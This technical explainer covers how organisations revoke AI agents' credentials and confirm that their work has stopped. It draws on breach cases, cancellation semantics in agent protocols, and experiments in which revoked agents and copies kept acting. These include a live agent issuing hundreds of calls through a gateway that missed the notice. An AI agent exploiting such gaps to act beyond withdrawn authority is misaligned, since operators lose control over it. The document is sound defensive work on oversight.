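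According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. The attacker read some customers' environment variables, which are settings that can include API keys and database passwords. Vercel had stored these variables in a form that its systems could turn back into readable text. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026, after completing its repairs.

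The employee had consented to Context.ai's app using a Google Workspace account, and that grant must have been valid when the attacker used the token. The companies agree on the attacker's route but don't publish when the attacker first used the token or when anyone revoked it. Context.ai says only that the theft happened before it shut down its AWS environment.

The published dates don't establish whether the attacker used the token after the product was discontinued or while it was still running. Either way, shutting down Context.ai's servers could not revoke the tokens, because Google kept its own record of the employee's consent and a stolen copy of the token would work without those servers.

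A company that closes an agent product should therefore cancel its users' tokens before deleting its own copies. The OAuth revocation standard requires the request to include the token, so a company that deletes its copies first would need another method, such as asking the provider to disable the whole app. The company should also tell everyone whose tokens it held as soon as it knows that an intruder could have reached those tokens. Context.ai informed one customer in March and the other affected users in April.

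Vercel's employee had created a connection to a company that Vercel didn't do business with, so a list of Vercel's suppliers wouldn't have included it. Employers can prevent this by requiring an administrator's approval before staff connect new apps to their work accounts. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's Google app, so other organisations could search their own records for it.

The stolen environment variables created the same difficulty as Cloudflare's support cases. Vercel warns customers that deleting their projects or account doesn't remove the risk. A stolen database password still works at the database after the Vercel account is deleted. Customers have to replace each secret at the service that accepts it. Vercel advises doing this before deleting anything, presumably because the project shows which secrets need replacing.

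### Keys shared by several agents

If Dana's and Lee's agents use the same key, the service can't tell them apart. The company can cancel the key and stop both, or leave it active and let Dana's agent keep its access. It may wait until it can give Lee's agent a new key, and the exposure window lasts until then.

Shared keys are common because they are convenient. GitHub lists as advantages that one token can serve a whole server and that anyone with access to the server can use it to deploy software. Suppose Dana is one of those users and has to lose access. Deleting her account on the server doesn't revoke the token, so if she or her agent has already copied it, the copy still works.

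During the Drift breach, Salesloft had to replace the client keys it managed centrally for OAuth connections, which invalidated all the affected tokens. This was the right choice when an attacker had taken tokens belonging to many customers, but it would be disproportionate for one misbehaving agent.

The fix is to give each agent its own credential. On GitHub, a company can create a separate app for each agent and limit it to certain repositories. The app's installation tokens expire after an hour. If a service issues only one key, a broker can still separate the agents, because each agent presents a different ticket to the broker. If there is no sign that anyone has stolen the shared key, the company can issue a separate new key to each agent that will keep access, confirm that each new key works, and then cancel the shared key.

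### Access restored from a backup or copied agent

Restoring an agent from a backup brings back the credentials it held at the time. Suppose Dana leaves on Monday and her company later restores her agent from Sunday's copy. The refresh tokens in that copy won't work if the company cancelled them at the providers. But if the company removed the API key only by deleting a file on Dana's machine, the restored key works, and the nightly job starts using it again.

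A backup of the authorization server can do more damage, because restoring it can undo revocations. If the company revokes Dana's grant on Monday and then restores Sunday's database, the server lists the grant as valid again. Version numbers can also be rolled back. If Monday's revocation raised the number from 7 to 8 and the restored database contains 7, all the old credentials match again. The company can prevent this by keeping a separate log of revocations and applying it before a restored server accepts requests. It can also set the version number higher than any it has used before.

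Copying an agent can also let each copy use a permission meant for only one. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, study agents that change their own code, produce several successors and sometimes return to an earlier version. In their constructed example, an agent that may spend 100 units on payments produces two successors. A system that checks each successor separately gives both the same limit, so together they can spend 200.

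Copies can also combine permissions in ways that nobody approved. If one copy can read sensitive data and another can send data outside the company, together they can leak it, though neither could alone. And if an operator revokes the original agent while a copy is offline, the copy may return later with a stored grant that still appears valid.

Zhu and Wang's protocol gives every launched version of an agent its own identity and a number that the system never reuses. Two versions have different identities even if their files are identical. The system then applies these rules:

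1. When a new version replaces an old one, the system blocks the old version and activates the new one in a single step. A crash can't leave both running.
2. When an agent splits into copies, they divide what remains of its authority. If the original had spent 30 of its 100 units, two copies would share the remaining 70.
3. When someone restores an earlier version, it receives a new number and needs a new authorisation. Money that the agent has already spent stays spent.
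4. When an operator revokes an agent, its descendants lose the authority they got from it at their next request, however long they have been offline. A descendant can continue only under an independent grant.

In tests, Zhu and Wang's prototype gave the expected answer for all 32 prepared decisions in each of two software arrangements. A separate checker accepted the 64 resulting records and rejected all 28 records that the researchers had altered. The prototype also passed tests in which it crashed at 16 different points. The researchers then repeated the decisions with two existing self-modifying systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of versions.

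These were prepared cases, so they show that the prototype follows its rules but don't measure how often restored or copied agents regain access in practice. The prototype also doesn't verify who sends a request, which a working system would have to do. Like a broker, it controls only the actions that pass through it.

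## How can an operator know that access and work in progress have stopped?

An agent's work can continue after an operator revokes its access token. Suppose Dana's agent asks a mailing service at 4:58 to send a price list to 300 customers at 5:15. The service checks the agent's token and queues the job. At 5:00 an operator revokes the token, and the authorization server reports success. At 5:15 a worker program takes the job from the queue and sends all 300 messages. The worker uses the mailing service's own credentials and doesn't check the agent's token, because the service already checked it at 4:58.

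The revocation itself worked, since the agent can't queue another mailing. Cancelling the job might have stopped this mailing, but the agent could then have started a new one. The operator needs both, and needs evidence that both succeeded. Zhu and Wang compare what several common signs establish, including these three:

| What the operator sees | What it shows | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
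| A reply to a cancellation request | The other system accepted the request or tried to act on it | The task finishes, or work it has handed to others does |
| The agent's process has exited | One process has stopped | Queued jobs, scheduled jobs and sub-agents carry on |
| A successful reply to a revocation request | The authorization server no longer accepts that token | A service relies on a cached answer, or finishes a job it has already accepted |

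In this example the operator could have all three signs by 5:01, fourteen minutes before the messages go out.

### What a cancellation reply promises

An agent's software can cancel an ordinary Model Context Protocol (MCP) request by sending a notice or, over the web, by closing the connection it is waiting on. According to MCP's *Cancellation* (2026), the server should then stop processing, but it may ignore a notice if it has already finished or can't cancel the request. The agent's software should ignore any later response, so it may discard a message showing that the work finished. The same can happen after a timeout, when the software should also cancel the request and stop waiting.

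MCP handles longer jobs as tasks, which moved from the experimental part of the core standard into an extension in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server returns a task identifier that the client uses to check progress. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the text of the extension, requires a server to acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but the server is "not obligated to actually stop the work". After the acknowledgement, the task may still show as "working" and may end as "completed". The client may delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it sends the request. An operator who needs evidence that the work has stopped should keep the identifier and continue checking until the task reaches a final status.

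Even a final status of "cancelled" can be misleading. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* page for C# programmers, the software marks a task as cancelled before it signals the tool to stop. Later updates can't change a final status, so if the tool ignores the signal and sends the 300 messages, the task will still show as cancelled.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that the server will attempt to cancel a task, but "success is not guaranteed". The server replies with the task's updated status. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* warns that, in its implementation, a "canceled" status acknowledges the intention to cancel and doesn't prove that an active worker has stopped. A lack of further updates is also weak evidence, because Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* tells developers to expect none after cancelling a task, so they may hear nothing from a worker that carries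 on.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The test programs contained no language model. They ran simple tools, then paused the run, cancelled it or let it time out, and logged when each tool's effect happened. Under Khan's standard for cancellations and timeouts, a run must have no further effects after the caller has seen the stop. Khan set similar standards for pauses, rejections and restarts, and each framework failed at least one of them.

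A tool running in a separate thread from the main program could finish its work after the framework had reported the cancellation. Timeouts varied more between frameworks. One did not allow a timeout on a tool it couldn't cancel, which at least warns the developer. Another kept the caller waiting past the deadline, and the tool's action still took effect. In all five frameworks that can pause for a person's approval before an action, a parallel branch of the work went ahead while one branch waited.

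Khan designed these programs to test whether the failures can happen, so they don't show how often they do. A collection of 13 public incidents confirms that cancellation also fails outside the laboratory. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every effect has to pass through. Like a broker, the gate works only if the agent has no way around it.

### Six stages from the command to its effect

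Revocation notices can also fail without producing an error. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues consider a system in which the issuer sends a notice to receivers, and each receiver passes it to several gateways that admit or refuse agents' calls. They divide the process into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0, issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
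| C1, queued | The sender has stored a signed notice for delivery |
| C2, acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed that the notice arrived |
| C3, stored | The receiver has verified the notice and stored it |
| C4, enforced | Every gateway has started refusing the agent and has returned a receipt |
| C5, effect prevented | No forbidden effect has happened during a stated period |

For a permission e and an observation period W, revocation is complete only if

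Complete(e, W) = C0, together with C4 and C5 at every gateway that might accept e

Reaching C1, C2 and C3 shows progress, but the first four stages (C0 to C3) can't prove completion. Liu and colleagues show this by comparing two possible runs. In one, the receiver passes the notice to every gateway, and they all refuse the agent. In the other, the receiver stores the notice but loses its connection to one gateway, which keeps using its cached permission and admits a call. The records from C0 to C3 are identical in both runs, so a program that has only those records can't confirm that the first run is complete without wrongly confirming the second.

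Better record-keeping at the first four stages doesn't solve this. The program needs evidence from the gateways and the effects, or a further guarantee about how the system behaves. It would help to guarantee that gateways refuse access when they receive no messages, as Deochake's heartbeats do.

Many existing confirmations cover only the early part of this sequence. An acknowledged CAEP event reaches C2, and the optional completion notice in Parecki's Global Token Revocation proposal covers only the issuer's own tokens and sign-ins.

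### The 16-host test

Liu and colleagues used 16 cloud servers for the second run. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent signed CAEP events to two receivers, A and B, which each controlled four of the eight gateways. After each revocation, a test program made 225 calls through the gateways, each an attempt to create a file or a database row. The researchers counted the files and rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' answers.

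To create the fault, they blocked only the connections that receiver B used to update its gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and agents' calls could still reach the gateways.

| Condition | Did both receivers store the notice? | Calls admitted | Files and rows created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Yes | 0 of 225 | 0 |
| Receiver B can't update its gateways | Yes | 112 of 225 | 112 |
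| Connection restored | Yes | 0 of 225 | 0 |

The researchers repeated this sequence 30 times, then repeated the whole experiment on a new set of servers. Every repetition gave the same numbers. In the faulty condition, half the gateways still admitted the agent even though Keycloak had received a success reply from receiver B and receiver B had the notice on disk.

The test's layout determined the figure of 112 in advance. The program spread its calls evenly, so each gateway received 28, except one of receiver A's, which received 29. Receiver B's four gateways therefore handled 4 × 28 = 112 calls, or 49.78% of the total. With six gateways, receiver B would have handled 168. The researchers caused the fault in all 60 repetitions, so the percentage doesn't estimate how often revocation fails.

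The design of the fault makes the cause clear, because the calls worked while the gateways had no notice and failed as soon as it arrived. A general network failure would also have stopped some calls from taking effect, so nobody could have told a refusal from an outage. When the researchers replaced their own gateway controls with an independently written policy engine, the fault again let through 112 calls.

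Adding polling as a second delivery method may not fix such a fault. In a related test, a receiver collected an event by polling, but polling can't retrieve a pushed event that a receiver has already acknowledged, because the sender no longer keeps it. The sender would need to keep the event until the gateways return receipts, or the gateways would need another place to read it.

### The live-agent test

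The 225 calls followed a script, but an agent can react to a refusal, so Liu and colleagues tested an agent from MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks that use MCP tools. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and worked on ten file and database tasks. The researchers revoked its access after its first tool call finished but before it saw the result. They ran each task twice with normal delivery and twice with the fault.

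| | Normal delivery | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with calls after revocation | 17 | 18 |
| Calls after revocation | 31 | 344 |
| Calls admitted | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer calls under normal delivery because it usually gave up soon after a refusal. An operator who sees a revoked agent stop making calls can't conclude that every gateway would refuse it, because the agent may have stopped after a single refusal. Counting admitted calls would also overstate the damage, because the agent produced fewer effects than it made admitted calls. In two of the faulty runs, it made further calls without changing anything.

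The test used one small model, which completed its task in only 4 of 60 runs. Those 60 included 20 runs in which the agent kept its access. The test shows that an agent choosing its own actions can exploit a gateway that missed a notice, even if the agent isn't trying to evade anyone. It doesn't establish how many effects another agent would produce.

Liu and colleagues also wrote a monitoring program that combines the receipts with the observed effects. The operator must set the list of gateways, the expected calls and the observation period in advance. The program then reports that revocation is complete within those limits, that some gateways haven't enforced it, that evidence is missing, or that a forbidden call or effect occurred. A forbidden effect that has already happened still counts even if a receipt arrives later.

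They checked these rules on eight prepared cases, only one of which was complete. A rule that accepted a stored notice as completion was wrong in seven cases. Requiring receipts from every gateway reduced the errors to five, and the full rule made none. The researchers designed the program with these cases in mind, so the test checks its logic but provides little evidence of its accuracy elsewhere. Recording receipts from 1,024 gateways took 3.8 seconds, and checking them took less than a hundredth of a second in most trials.

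### Accounting for work already under way

The monitoring program can miss work that starts after its observation period ends, such as Dana's 5:15 mailing if the period ends at 5:10. Zhu and Wang's method instead follows each piece of work until that work can no longer have an effect.

They call their goal "root-scoped quiescence", which means that nobody can use the authority withdrawn from one root, such as Dana, to start a new effect. Work under Lee's authority may continue, so the rest of the system doesn't have to be idle. The method has four steps:

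1. **Withdraw the authority.** The system retires Dana's current authority so that nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. In the same step, it fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already in transit.
2. **Place a barrier where each service accepts effects.** From then on, the service refuses any effect that depends on the retired authority. It issues a receipt for each relevant effect that it accepted before the barrier.
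3. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message between services has its own identifier. The system must establish that a listed service accepted it, that a barrier refused it or that it expired.
4. **Return a verdict.** Revocation is complete, not complete or unknown.

Whether the barrier stops Dana's mailing depends on where it is placed. If the service rechecks her authority just before it sends the messages, the barrier stops them. If the service checks only when a job enters the queue, it accepted this job at 4:58, before the barrier existed. The system could then return "complete" with a receipt for the mailing, and the messages would still go out at 5:15, so an operator should read the receipts as well as the verdict.

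The third step is necessary because two services can both correctly report that they have no work while a job is in transit between them. Suppose a scheduler sends a job to the mailing service and then reports that it has nothing left to send. The mailing service reports an empty queue because the job hasn't arrived yet. Comparing message identifiers shows that the scheduler sent a job that no service has accounted for.

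The system returns "not complete" if it finds a live job, a message that is unaccounted for or an effect that got past a barrier. If it finds none of these but evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, it returns "unknown". Waiting longer or retrying more often can't by itself turn "unknown" into "complete". A service may offer no way to query its jobs, install a barrier or confirm that old work has expired, and it could then look the same from outside whether or not a job was still waiting.

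### The 17 test cases

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 prepared cases. In five of them, a separate worker process scheduled an effect before the operator did anything. The operator later asked it to cancel, and it acknowledged the request before attempting the effect. The outcome depended on what else the operator had done:

| Operator's action | Cases | The scheduled effect |
|---|---|---|
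| Cancellation alone | 2 | Went through both times |
| Cancellation and withdrawal of authority | 1 | Went through |
| Cancellation, withdrawal and a barrier | 2 | The barrier refused it both times |

In two more cases, the barrier blocked the effect after the system restarted, and blocked a process that had loaded its information before the withdrawal.

The other ten cases tested the verdicts and the records behind them. The prototype returned "unknown" when a service provided too little information or had no barrier, and "not complete" when a job was open or a message was in transit. It let one job continue under a second person's authority. In another case, it issued receipts for two effects that the service had accepted before the barrier. In the last four, it rejected invalid authorisations and conflicting records. All 17 cases matched Zhu and Wang's predictions. A separate checking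 program produced the same results and rejected all 44 records that they had deliberately altered.

The prototype involved no outside providers and made no network requests, and the effects were entries in a local record. The cases support the design's logic, including the need for a barrier, but they don't show that a mail provider or another company's agent could supply one. An operator who applied this method today would probably have to record "unknown" for most of the services that Dana's agent uses.

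### A drill for Dana's agent

Dana's company can apply both methods in a drill without building either system. It should use a test agent that has the same kinds of connections as Dana's agent and acts for a test user, so that a mistake doesn't affect real customers.

1. **List the enforcement points.** These include the mail service, every server of the customer database, the tool that uses the API key, and any outside agent that received access. The authorization servers belong on the list too, because the agent could ask them for new tokens. So do the queues and schedulers that hold its work.
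2. **Choose a harmless call for each and try it.** The agent might read a test customer's record or send a message to a test mailbox. If a call fails before revocation, its failure afterwards proves nothing.
3. **Leave some work under way.** The company schedules a test message for later, starts a long task and leaves the nightly job in place.
4. **Revoke access and cancel the work.** The operator uses the same commands as in a real incident and notes the time and every reply.
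5. **Repeat the calls at every enforcement point.** The operator uses saved copies of the test credentials and tries to get a new token with the old refresh token.
6. **Inspect the effects independently.** Someone with a separate account looks in the test mailbox, reads the database's own log and checks for new files.
7. **Record each result as stopped, not stopped or unknown.** A missing answer counts as unknown.

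The operator should make the calls directly rather than through the agent. An agent may give up after one refusal, as the live-agent test showed, and leave the other enforcement points untested.

A refusal might also come from an outage. To rule this out, the operator makes the same call at the same time with a second test user in Lee's position. If Lee's call works and the call from Dana's agent fails, revocation is the likely reason. If both fail, either the service is down or the company has removed access that Lee should have kept. The company should test the shared research sub-agent this way too, because it should still work for Lee.

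One refusal from the customer database isn't enough if several servers handle its requests. Suppose one of eight servers missed the notice and each call goes to a server at random. A single call has a 7 in 8 chance of missing the faulty server. After *n* calls, the chance of having missed it every time is

(7/8)ⁿ

If calls are routed at random among eight servers, the chance of never reaching the one that failed is about 7% after 20 calls and falls below 1% only after 35. Calling each server directly takes eight calls and shows which one failed.

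The calls should continue until the longest exposure window on the list has passed. The agent's access tokens last an hour, so a call at 12:10 after a revocation at noon may work even though every system is behaving as designed. The nightly job needs a check the next morning. A completed record might look like this invented one, for a revocation at noon:

| Enforcement point | Result of the test | Independent check | Record |
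|---|---|---|---|
| Mail service | Accepted the old token until 12:40, then refused it | The mail log shows no later access | Stopped after 40 minutes |
| Mail provider's authorization server | Refused to issue a new token | Its log shows no new token | Stopped |
| Customer database | One of eight servers accepted a call at 1:30 | The query log shows the read | Not stopped |
| Tool with the API key | Accepted the call | The tool created a file | Not stopped |
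| Mailing service's queue | Reported the job as cancelled | The test message arrived at 5:15 | Not stopped |
| Nightly job | Did not run | No summary the next morning | Stopped |
| Mapping agent at another company | The company didn't answer | None | Unknown |

Without the independent check, the operator would have counted the service's own reply about the cancelled mailing as success. If a late notice reaches the eighth database server, the operator should add to the record the time the server began refusing calls, and keep the original failure there too.

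In a real incident, the company may have no copies of the agent's credentials to test with, so it has to rely on the services' logs and the results of the last drill. Liu and colleagues suggest that software that coordinates high-impact work could hold new tool calls until receipts arrive from the gateways, or end the affected tasks. For Dana's agent, that could mean holding all its mailings until the mailing service confirms its queue is empty.

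### Services off the list and effects that remain

The drill tests only what is on the list. If Dana's agent created a deploy key that nobody recorded, that key can still work after every listed service refuses the agent. Using a test agent makes such a key harder to notice, because the test agent has only the connections the company knew to give it. Comparing the list with the real agent's network traffic and bills from outside services may reveal some omissions, but can't prove that none remain.

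The drill also can't show what happens after it ends. A check the next morning won't catch a job scheduled for the end of the quarter, and a service may later restore an old permission from a backup. The company should repeat the drill when it adds a connection or a provider changes how it revokes access.

Other agents may also keep acting on information that the revoked agent gave them. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a smart-home service in which a planning agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule. When the planner's output was blocked after the assistant had read it, the assistant still used its own permission to send a lamp an average of 13 faulty commands per run, the same number as with no intervention. If Dana's agent has given the report agent wrong figures, removing all of Dana's authority won't stop another agent from using the finished report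 under Lee's authority.

Revocation also can't undo what the agent has already done. Customers still have the price list that the mailing service sent, and a thief still has any records that the agent disclosed. Zhu and Wang treat repairing such effects as separate work that needs its own authorisation. If the price list was wrong, someone with current access to the mailing service has to send the correction, because Dana's agent no longer can.
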